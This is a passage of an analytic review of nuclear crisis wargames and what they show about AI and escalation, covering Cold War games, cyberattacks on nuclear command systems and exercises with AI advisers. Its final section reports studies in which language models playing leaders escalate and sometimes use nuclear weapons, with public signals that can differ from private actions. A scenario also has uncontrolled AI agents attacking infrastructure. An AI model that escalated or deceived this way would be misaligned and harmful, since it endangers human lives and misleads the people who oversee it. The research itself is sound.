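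Players may also guess what the study is about. A team that receives a page about its new AI adviser will suspect that the adviser matters, and its players may act trusting to help the researchers or distrustful to look clever. In their study of cyberattacks on NC3, Schneider and colleagues gave every team one handout about its ability to carry out such attacks and another about its own vulnerability to them, even if the handouts only said that the team had neither. This stops one group from receiving a hint that the other lacks, though players can still guess the subject.

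Designers and umpires can steer the outcome without meaning to. If an umpire rules that a conventional attack has failed, a nuclear one becomes more tempting. Tecott warns that adjudicators often work in a hurry, with teaching goals in mind, and may push a game toward the outcome they want without admitting it. Goldblum and Reddie add that a sponsor may want a result that justifies a weapons programme. Fixed rules remove the umpire's discretion during play, but the designer makes similar choices when writing them. Letting outsiders read the rules and rerun the game is a better safeguard.

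### Numbers and reasons

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lack sufficient control games, adequate statistics and a proper account of errors and biases. They don't list the games or say how many they reviewed, so readers can't check this claim. It is plausible, though, because human games are expensive to repeat. Suppose six teams play with an AI adviser and six without, and four of the first group use nuclear weapons but only one of the second. If the adviser had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 24 per cent of the time.

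League and Dawson's proposed remedy includes running many more games with language models as players. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had already argued that such games provide data about the models, not about people. They think much of a wargame's value comes from learning how and why players reach a decision, especially if the game is played only once or twice, so the debrief is essential.

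Knowing why teams acted can keep readers from misinterpreting the count in a small study. If three of those four teams attacked because they had misread a rule, readers could learn this from the transcript but not from the total. Teams' reasons can also help distinguish the ways AI might affect decisions, since one team may attack because its adviser sounded certain and another because it ran out of time. But players can be wrong about their own motives, and researchers can't tell from four teams' explanations how often other teams would do the same.

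Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider likewise think that wargames are better at explaining outcomes than at predicting them. Tecott objects that knowing the cause of a behaviour should make it somewhat easier to predict, and that running a well-designed game many times should change a researcher's estimate of the probable effect. Tecott seems right about the direction of an effect, such as whether an AI adviser makes teams more willing to attack, if the game resembles the real decision in the ways that matter.

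## Why human players rarely use nuclear weapons in wargames

Teams that play governments in a realistic crisis usually avoid nuclear weapons, sometimes even when the game's designers tried to tempt them. SIGNAL is an exception, since players used nuclear weapons in nearly three quarters of its games. The usual restraint poses a problem for several arguments about AI, because they rely on older theories in which frightened governments fire first.

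### Theories that predict a first strike

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*, in which two governments both prefer peace but each may attack because it thinks the other is about to. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer as 0 in peace, 100 if it is struck first and 60 if it strikes first (the figures are invented). If *q* is the probability that the rival is about to attack, the expected harm from waiting is 100*q*, so striking first is better once *q* passes 0.6. If new technology lets the attacker destroy more of the rival's arsenal, reducing the harm from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 0.3. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side a reason to raise its estimate of *q*. When both have a secure second strike, striking first is almost as harmful as being struck first,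 so neither should strike unless it is nearly certain that the other is about to.

A government can face *use-or-lose* pressure even when no rival is about to launch nuclear weapons, because it only has to believe that its own weapons, or the systems that carry orders to them, will soon stop working. Schneider and colleagues quote a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, that the superpowers might worry enough about the vulnerability of their command systems to seriously consider striking first.

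The third theory starts with a conventional war. In 1982 the political scientist Barry Posen argued that if NATO fought such a war on its northern flank, it could unintentionally threaten Soviet nuclear forces there. A state whose nuclear forces are threatened might protect itself by raising its nuclear alert, letting field commanders fire nuclear weapons or automating the launch. These steps reduce the pressure to shoot first, but they make a mistaken launch easier.

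Other scholars expect uncertainty about new technology to make governments careful. Still others think confidence is more dangerous than fear, because a government that believes it can disarm its rival may try a counterforce attack, which targets the rival's nuclear forces. Reporters, academics and officials who discuss nuclear escalation pay less attention to the reasons for caution than to the reasons to fire, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) complained. Wargames are one of the few settings where people can observe how both affect decisions.

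### Two games at RAND

In the 1950s two divisions of RAND built rival political wargames, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares them using the RAND archives.

The mathematicians wanted a game that could test strategies scientifically. For two weeks in 1954, their players ran nineteen countries between them, each with a five-commodity economy, on boards that everyone could see. The rules fixed the damage from hydrogen bombs, so the target of an attack might lose 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent of its population. In one early game, the American and Soviet sides began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran a fictional Middle East, then occupied both countries. The last round also ended in atomic war.

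RAND's social scientists thought this was ridiculous and made their own game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played governments, and the longest rounds lasted a month. Players sent their moves secretly through referees, while a committee called "Nature" introduced famines, riots and the deaths of leaders. Three State Department officers joined the last round. Nobody used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison later wrote of the players' "sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that people who had demanded bold policies in print became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

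Emery argues that the realism of the second game engaged players' emotions, and so their moral intuitions, even though they never used moral language. That may be right, but the games also differed in their rules, players, pace, secrecy and refereeing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism. The social scientists told most teams to act as they thought their governments would, so the teams' restraint partly reflects how specialists believed Moscow and Paris would act. At one point the Soviet team chose a conciliatory foreign policy, which gave the Americans little reason to fire. Four games without nuclear use are also compatible with a true rate of nuclear use as high as 53 per cent. Emery admits that the mathematicians may have fired so readily because they were testing the limits of a new game.

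### Twenty-six games with senior Americans

The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US government. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Some of the players were very senior. The sample includes at least one of the Sigma games on Vietnam, whose players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and Generals Earl Wheeler and Curtis LeMay, according to the Hoover Institution.

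Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games. Emery reports that they did so when American troops faced serious defeat, and that they regretted it. Players in the other games held back against opponents with and without nuclear weapons, even when nuclear use would have helped them tactically.

Pauly searched the records for players' reasons for not using nuclear weapons. Players mentioned fear of retaliation or escalation in twelve games, doubts about military usefulness in nine, damage to reputation in eight, ethics in three and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that fear of retaliation was the only recorded reason in five games, and doubts about usefulness in one. The other reasons were always recorded alongside at least one more, so we can't tell from the records whether a concern such as reputation would have stopped anyone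 by itself.

Ludvik also finds roughly a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In a game called DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive, but players could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Pauly classed this as ambiguous, although the players seem to have doubted that the weapons would be useful.

A more serious problem is that players in some games may have had no reason to consider using nuclear weapons, so their restraint needs no explanation. The appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis", and this may be an example. NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and it was unsurprising that it used no nuclear weapons. If ten of the 26 games were like this, the relevant rate of nuclear use would be 2 in 16 (12.5 per cent) instead of 2 in 26 (7.7 per cent). Readers would need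 the original game files to find the actual number of such games.

The officials were also much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. If that difference holds generally, experiments with students will overstate how readily leaders would use nuclear weapons.

### Proud Prophet

The best-known counterexample is Proud Prophet, the Pentagon game of 1983. Jones (2026) retells it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. Several hundred people took part in twelve days of round-the-clock play spread over seven weeks, and Schelling directed the umpires. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins, which hid their involvement from the other players.

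In this account, the Soviet team attacks Bonn with a biological agent and then invades West Germany. When Soviet forces begin to break through, Weinberger orders the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responds in kind. Both sides move on to larger weapons against ports and bridges, then to strategic strikes on military targets, and finally to all-out attack, leaving half a billion people dead.

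It is hard to know how accurate this account is, because the Pentagon declassified the after-action report with so many deletions that the findings are missing. The story comes mainly from a book by Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game; a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create it; and an article by the journalist William Langewiesche. At least one detail is inconsistent. Jones describes strikes on Baltiysk and near Kaliningrad, both in the Soviet Union's western corner, but then writes that the European part of the country remained untouched until the last stage.

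If the main sequence is right, Weinberger fired the first nuclear shot to stop a conventional defeat, and surprise attack or a failing command system had little to do with it. Players in Pauly's two exceptions were tempted for the same reason. Distrust became important later, when the two sides explained themselves over a hotline and neither believed the other.

The American team was also following NATO's existing doctrine, whose final stage was a general nuclear response. Weinberger could have refused, but the game was meant to test the plans, so everyone had a reason to carry them out. Participants in an exercise can have even less choice. According to the National Security Archive, NATO designed Able Archer 83, held that November, to practise releasing nuclear weapons. The nuclear strikes in it are therefore no evidence of whether commanders would want to fire.

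The Soviet team was made up of American officials and analysts, so its massive retaliation shows that two groups of Americans had different ideas about how Moscow would respond. It can't show which group was right, though Jones takes it as a sign that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. Jones adds that wargames in 2004 and 2018 ended in much the same way, but doesn't describe them. So Proud Prophet is good evidence that experienced people can follow a plan into a disaster none of them wants, but it doesn't show how often they would.

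### The International Crisis Wargame

Schneider and colleagues could compare teams because 115 of them faced the same crisis. The 580 players were split into groups of four to six, and each group acted as the cabinet of an invented country called Our State. They played online and at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Seventy-one per cent were American, and 56 per cent were senior professionals with at least fifteen years' experience.

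In the first scenario, Other State, a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength, stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares the region its own and says it will defend the territory by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, a team chose from a list of sixteen actions and wrote down its plan, with nobody playing Other State.

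The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An *exploit* was a cyber tool with a high probability of stopping Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A *vulnerability* meant that Other State had such a tool against the team. If fear drives nuclear use, the teams with only a vulnerability should have fired most often, whereas if overconfidence does, the teams with an exploit should have.

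| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 0 | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 0 | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| All teams | 33% | 0 | 9% (9 of 97) |

In the second scenario, 85 per cent of teams ordered air attacks, 78 per cent attacked at sea and 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert. Yet most aimed to restore the borders, and only 37 per cent invaded the other side's territory in return. The rise in alerts from 33 to 81 per cent can't be attributed to any one cause, because an invasion and an enemy nuclear mobilisation happened at the same time.

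In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both. Many thought a covert cyberattack was less escalatory than a bomb. The exploit also encouraged teams to plan attacks on Other State's nuclear forces. Of the forty-three teams that described such a plan, twenty relied on the exploit, nineteen combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four did not use it.

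Most players whose command system was vulnerable said that this made them more careful with nuclear weapons. But some of them gave as a reason that their weapons might not work, and one wrote of "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". Players who doubted that their missiles would launch had not necessarily become more cautious about launching them.

The vulnerability also led several teams to plan to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to inform Other State. If that team had faced one of the many teams that attacked the rival's NC3 because it seemed a mild option, a successful cyberattack would have triggered a nuclear launch, even though neither team's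 plan would have looked like a decision to start a nuclear war. Nobody played Other State, so the game could not produce this outcome, and the 9 per cent leaves out the kind of inadvertent escalation that worries people most.

### Nine nuclear plans

The main result about nuclear use rests on nine plans that included it. Schneider and colleagues report percentages for each group, which are consistent with 6 of 28 exploit-only teams, 3 of 27 teams with both, and none of the 42 teams without an exploit. On those counts, if the exploit made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.5 per cent of the time, which is fairly strong evidence of an effect. But if one of the nine plans had come from a team without an exploit, the figure would be about 7 per cent.

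Finer comparisons provide much weaker evidence. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is little reason to think that a vulnerability restrains teams that have an exploit, because chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly half the time. Roughly 21 teams with only a vulnerability played the second scenario, and none used nuclear weapons, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent. The result contradicts the idea that a vulnerable command system makes leaders fire almost automatically, but there were too few teams to rule out a smaller increase in nuclear use.

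The cyber tool was a worst case. Schneider and colleagues say such an effective tool is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups. They chose it because earlier studies had found that cyber operations seldom change behaviour. If even an extreme threat had no effect, a realistic one probably wouldn't either. This reasoning holds for the vulnerability, where they found no first use, but not for the exploit. The near-perfect weapon emboldened some teams, but an unreliable one might not.

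These teams were not necessarily overconfident, because the handout told them the exploit would probably succeed. Teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence, since just over 30 per cent of them included one in their second plan anyway. Players also proposed to repair their own vulnerability, although the handout said it was unclear how. They apparently arrived believing that cyberattacks work well against other people. This also makes the comparison between teams with and without an exploit less clear, because some of the "no exploit" teams thought they had one.

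The vulnerability may have frightened players less than it would frighten a government. Players read that their command system was at risk, but they had no deadline for firing and no opponent was about to exploit the weakness. Use-or-lose pressure depends on believing that the chance to fire will disappear within minutes or hours. A team with an hour to discuss a written scenario may never have felt that pressure.

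Teams that included a nuclear expert chose to use nuclear weapons in 6 of 48 cases, compared with 3 of 49 for teams without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea, drawn from the Cold War games, that expertise makes players more restrained.

### Why players hold back

IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* explains that scholars have argued since the Cold War over whether governments avoid nuclear weapons because of a taboo or out of self-interest. Wargames have not settled the question. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the taboo remains strong, quoting a player who called firing first "a Rubicon". Ludvik reads the older games as showing a notable lack of support for the taboo, because so few officials mentioned ethics.

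Neither kind of quotation is decisive. A player who wants to avoid catastrophic deaths could be thinking of strangers, compatriots or both. Officials may also keep moral objections to themselves. The scholar Carol Cohn, who spent time among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s, found that raising humanitarian concerns made people seem emotional and inexpert. Emery therefore looks for morality in players' actions. That is reasonable, but if restraint counts as moral whether or not players talk about ethics, no transcript could count against the theory.

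Fear of retaliation has better support. All nine teams that used nuclear weapons in the International Crisis Wargame had an exploit, a tool that could stop the enemy from firing back. One player proposed disabling the rival's second strike and then attacking with nuclear weapons, but colleagues overruled the idea. Still, about 84 per cent of the teams with an exploit did not use nuclear weapons, perhaps because they worried that it would stop working. The Cold War players also showed restraint against opponents without nuclear weapons, which suggests that fear of retaliation isn't the whole explanation, although those opponents might have had nuclear-armed allies.

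Ordinary prudence could explain much of the remaining restraint. If air strikes would achieve a player's goals and nuclear weapons would turn every ally against them, the player has enough reason to avoid nuclear weapons even without a taboo or terror.

The setting of a wargame may also encourage restraint, because losing an invented province has no real consequences for a team, and its members may want to look responsible. The games with the most nuclear use, SIGNAL and the RAND mathematicians' game, were abstract contests in which players managed resources on a board. In the games with the least, teams discussed a crisis in role. This pattern fits Emery's view that realism makes people feel the consequences, but it fits equally well with the view that people behave respectably when they have to explain themselves to others.

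Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning players to versions of a game that differ in only one feature. Each change below should raise nuclear use if the explanation beside it is right, but most of the changes would also affect something else.

| Why players might hold back | Change that should raise nuclear use | What else it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | The rival has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally | Attacking a weaker country may seem more shameful |
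| Moral aversion | The target is a fleet far out at sea, not a base near a city | Other governments may object less |
| Doubts about usefulness | Conventional weapons cannot destroy the target | Players may guess that the designers want them to fire |
| Reputation | Nobody can trace the attack | The rival does not know whom to retaliate against |
| Artificial setting | Players earn less money if their country loses territory | Players may start to chase the money |

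Because of the confounds in the last column, no single experiment in the table would settle the question. For example, if players used nuclear weapons more often when nobody could trace the attack, they might be less worried about their reputation or less afraid of retaliation. A second experiment would have to separate the two, perhaps by making the attack public but leaving the rival unable to respond.

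Counting only final decisions also loses information, because so few teams use nuclear weapons. Researchers could record how often a player *proposes* nuclear use and what the others say to stop it. In one International Crisis Wargame team, a player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use the arsenal. The totals don't distinguish this team from one that never considered nuclear use.

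### From a reluctant team to a rare war

That impeachment couldn't happen so quickly in Washington. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, while the teams in these games mostly had to agree on a plan. If groups restrain their boldest member, the games will understate how often a leader acting alone would launch. Real stakes could instead make leaders less likely to launch than players are, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

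None of the 115 teams in the first scenario used nuclear weapons. Even if players behaved exactly like presidents, this result would not rule out nuclear use in one such crisis in a hundred, a risk that would be unacceptable for an airline or a power station.

Players' restraint is better evidence about the theories than about the yearly risk of nuclear war. It counts against any argument that treats a nuclear launch as the natural response to a vulnerable command system, including arguments in which AI creates the vulnerability. It counts much less against the claim that fear makes a launch somewhat more likely, which is all the theories require. In the International Crisis Wargame, the teams that used nuclear weapons were the ones that thought they could disarm their opponent. This suggests that writers on AI, who usually worry about a government whose submarines have become easier to track,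 should pay more attention to the state that gains an advantage.

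## Wargames that put AI or autonomous weapons in front of human players

No team in the International Crisis Wargame had to deal with an AI system. At least five other published exercises have given players autonomous weapons, AI advisers or a rival that relies on AI. These are more relevant to claims about AI and nuclear escalation, but none compares a crisis with AI to the same crisis without it.

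### One game at RAND

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND's Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues studied how AI and autonomous weapons might affect deterrence in conventional crises. They drew on a single wargame, set in a future East Asia where China was the strongest power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the question in the game was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if decisions happen at machine speed.

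A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, retells the moves:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser. The carrier is so old-fashioned that this makes little difference.
2. Japan and the United States hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously. China only watches.
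3. On its AI's instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship is lost.
5. The allies send forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
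6. China fires missiles at the allied fleets, which suffer casualties and withdraw. China declares victory. The Americans say that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

One of RAND's key takeaways is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but this is hard to see in the moves. The loss of the cargo ship may have followed from a machine's quick decision, but the first deaths came after the allies decided that they could no longer accept China's behaviour. The Sasakawa article attributes the escalation to two other causes, both of which could occur in a slow war. The Americans didn't understand what the Chinese AI was trying to do, and players found it easy to destroy an uncrewed machine. Wong also recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature", which describes how people reacted to the deaths.

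RAND calls the report exploratory, and a single game with no comparison group can't support more than that.

The report's most useful idea is that escalation depends separately on who makes the decisions and whose lives are at risk. Escalation should be least likely when people decide and machines do the fighting, since people can stop to think and losing a drone creates no need for revenge. It should be most likely when machines decide and people die. In the game, the allies were closer to the safe combination and China to the dangerous one. But China had also started the game by announcing that it would impose its will on the region, so its aims could explain its behaviour just as well as its reliance on machines.

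### The CSIS games and how little 29 players can rule out

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 and randomly assigned players to groups. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. All advised Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a secure second-strike capability.

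One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had scripted to become more violent whatever the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military moves. In the second, Purple fired missiles at Green's ally, killing up to 20 of the ally's soldiers and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

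CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose in the first round, how forceful those responses were, or which part of Purple's military network they wanted to attack. Players also rated, on a six-point scale, how far their military response might push Purple towards nuclear war, and these ratings did not differ significantly either. CSIS says this goes against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

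The games can't support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS varied only what players knew about the AI. Testing whether AI itself makes players more forceful would require some of them to face a Purple State without it. CSIS suggests such a version for future research.

The sample was also too small to reveal anything but an enormous effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Suppose a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other choose a forceful response. A standard measure of the gap is

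*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₂ − 2 arcsin √*p*₁

With *n* people in each group and the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the groups when *h* is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*). For groups of 14 and 15, that is 1.04. If half of one group chose a forceful response, about 93 per cent of the other would have to do so for the study to have that chance of detecting the difference.

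| People in each group | Rise from 50% that the study would detect four times in five |
|---|---|
| 14 or 15 | to 93% |
| 30 | to 83% |
| 100 | to 69% |
| 400 | to 60% |

A rise from 50 to 70 per cent would matter a great deal in a real crisis, but the CSIS games had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

Even this is generous, because it assumes that each player decided independently, but the players discussed the crisis with their group before answering. By the formula used earlier for correlated experts, 14 players whose answers have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure) give as much information as 3.9 independent players. With groups of that effective size, the study would miss even a rise from 50 to 100 per cent about four times in ten.

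The two groups differed significantly only after the strikes in the third round, when the players who knew about Purple's AI mostly chose limited attacks meant to leave a way out, while those who didn't know chose heavier conventional ones. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", partly to make up for what they didn't know. The difference in the first round was in the same direction, with medium-strength options making up 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices and 36 per cent of the informed group's.

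This evidence is weak too. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. Still, the games are better read as a hint that people act more forcefully when they know little about a rival's AI than as evidence that AI makes no difference.

### Players who want a person in charge

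*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on a much larger game, with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. In a scenario set in 2026, the teams advised an American president after a US aircraft carrier and its escorts met a large number of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

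In the first move, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained, assigning both conditions at random. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The organisers also randomised whether China then escalated or tried to preserve the status quo.

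China's behaviour affected what the teams did next. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on the first move. However, with about 24 teams in each group being compared, the game could reliably detect only effects as large as a rise from 50 to 86 per cent, so it may have missed smaller ones.

Every team faced the misfire, so the game can't show how often such weapons would misfire, or whether people would forgive a machine's error less readily than a frightened sailor's. The game also had no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

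In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) describes playing a similar game at the Hoover Institution as one of the generals advising President Xi. The generals had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that could tell friend from foe and coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The hub was 95 per cent accurate in tests, which would mean about ten mistakes in classifying 200 ships and aircraft. Keating's team switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the scenario, the hub malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway.

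All the groups in Keating's game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This is encouraging evidence that people want a human in the loop, at least when they have time to talk it over. We can learn little from the game about whether having one prevents accidents, because the accident was apparently scripted.

The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar wariness in an exercise it ran for the US State Department on AI in NC3. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes players advising a national leader in a crisis among four invented countries. Over several rounds, the players considered whether to add AI to their nuclear systems, how to respond when a rival did so, whether to merge their data into one stream, and whether to rely on software for advice and targeting. In one round, an enemy attacked the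 advice software.

Players trusted human sources of advice more than machine ones, though the exercise couldn't measure by how much. Some pointed out that people may overrate human intelligence reports. Players were fairly relaxed about CasX, a program meant to reduce casualties, but argued about DialY, which analysed escalation risk. Some were willing to test the systems' accuracy during a crisis but were not comfortable using them.

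This distrust is the opposite of automation bias, and it won't necessarily appear in other groups. The players included AI researchers who kept asking about testing and tampered data. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different with decision-makers who had little technical background. Advisers may also be more likely to defer to a machine if they have thirty seconds to question it rather than half an hour.

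The exercise was better at exposing a misunderstanding about "explainability". The AI researchers meant technical methods for showing how a model reached its answer, while policymakers often meant that an expert could explain the answer to them. A general and an engineer could therefore agree that a warning system must be explainable but expect different things from it. Wehsener and colleagues overstate their findings when they say that their interviews, panels and exercise "validated" many well-established risks. Specialists who raise a familiar worry show only that they know about it, which a workshop could also establish.

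### An attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, describes four two-hour exercises with 11 to 14 participants each. Participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security, and they didn't know who had attacked them. If nobody took part twice, there were 50 players: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

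A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, leaving 26 people dead in Los Angeles. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- **China.** The attack would be an act of war. The United States should respond assertively and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** The United States should build a broad coalition, preferably including China.
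- **An AI system that nobody controls.** The United States should quickly cooperate with China to lock down networks before the system spreads further.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking it for deep technical cooperation, and one that had mobilised in the first week would have threatened the country whose help it needed most.

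Such a choice can be sensitive to the estimated probability that China is guilty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mobilising against an innocent China does 100 units of harm and cooperating with a guilty one does 50. If *q* is the probability of guilt, mobilising is better when 50*q* exceeds 100(1 − *q*), which happens when *q* is above two thirds. One misleading intelligence report that raised *q* from 60 to 70 per cent would then be enough to change the policy from cooperation to mobilisation.

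This gives some support to one step in stories of catalytic war, from blaming the wrong state to acting against it. But the players were mostly saying what they would do if they knew the culprit. Officials who realise they don't know who is responsible might wait. The players also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military command systems, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots. However, they said that fear of another attack would push them towards more aggressive responses.

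Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs and do not present the four exercises as an experiment. Their report is a list of what worried participants. The list is useful because any government could start work on faster attribution now.

### An hour to discuss a few seconds

People play all of these games at a human pace, but the usual fear about AI is that events will move too fast for people. Better statistics can't fix this mismatch. Keating's team had what Keating calls a tense discussion about a system meant to save "precious seconds". If a team spends an hour on an exchange that would last 40 seconds, it has 90 times as long as the people it represents.

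The CSIS players tried to slow their operations to leave room for diplomacy. That was sensible, but they might not be able to do it in a crisis that moves at machine speed.

Extra time probably makes players more careful, so the games probably understate the danger. But a group can also use the time to talk itself into an elaborate plan it wouldn't have attempted in a hurry. A tabletop exercise can't test whether speed causes escalation unless the organisers vary the speed.

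It helps to divide a machine-speed crisis into parts, because people can play some of them quite realistically.

| Part of the crisis | Can people play it? | What remains unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and commanders set the machines' rules beforehand | Yes | Nobody loses a ship if the rules are bad |
| Machines react to one another | No. Software, dice or an umpire must supply the result | The result depends on whoever wrote the software or the script |
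| An operator has seconds to approve or stop an action | Only with a screen and a real clock | The operator knows that nobody will die |
| Leaders make their first decision after the machines have acted | Yes, with a real clock | Players are rested and expecting a crisis |

The slow decisions people make before any shooting matter a great deal, because decisions on both sides can together lead to a fight that nobody decided to start that day. Suppose Blue programs its ships to jam any drone within 30 km and to fire on any drone within 10 km, while Red programs its drones to fly towards whatever is jamming them. Each rule looks defensible on its own. But when a Red drone strays within 30 km, the ship jams it, the drone turns towards the ship, and the ship shoots it down. At 900 km/h, the drone covers the 20 km between the two limits in 80 seconds.

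Tabletop exercises are a good way to study why people write such rules. In RAND's 2020 game, players tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, and at the Senkakus the Chinese side did nothing in response. A player who loosens the rules to send a message may therefore accept a higher risk of accidents for no benefit.

Designers need another source for what the machines then do to one another. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial wargame to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. This works for a battle between companies of vehicles, because engineers can at least estimate how well a sensor or gun performs. There are no comparable statistics for two rival command systems in a nuclear crisis.

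Organisers could collect rules from 30 Red teams and 30 Blue teams, use them to run all 900 pairings on a computer, and count how many end in shooting. They could then run the same pairings with a pause for human approval. The difference between the two counts would be evidence about the effect of speed, although the 900 pairings would reflect the choices of only 60 teams, and the computer's model of ships and sensors could be wrong.

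An umpire who simply announces that the machines have started shooting is assuming the step that most needs evidence. The misfire in Lamparth's game is an assumption of this kind. It was a reasonable way to study the teams' decisions before and after the misfire, and the game's evidence is strongest there. Teams set the rules for the weapon beforehand and make the first human decision after it fires.

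Even that decision needs a time limit. Organisers could give half the teams an hour and the other half ten minutes, with the same information. A difference in their choices would be direct evidence of the effect of decision time. The game would still not reproduce the exhaustion of a real crisis or the fear of a president who believes that missiles are coming.

### What games played by language models are evidence of

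Researchers have also used language models as players, because they can play hundreds of games cheaply and without tiring. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found much more nuclear use. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. It picked the action from about 30 descriptions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.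 Occasionally, the program simulated an accident by replacing the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

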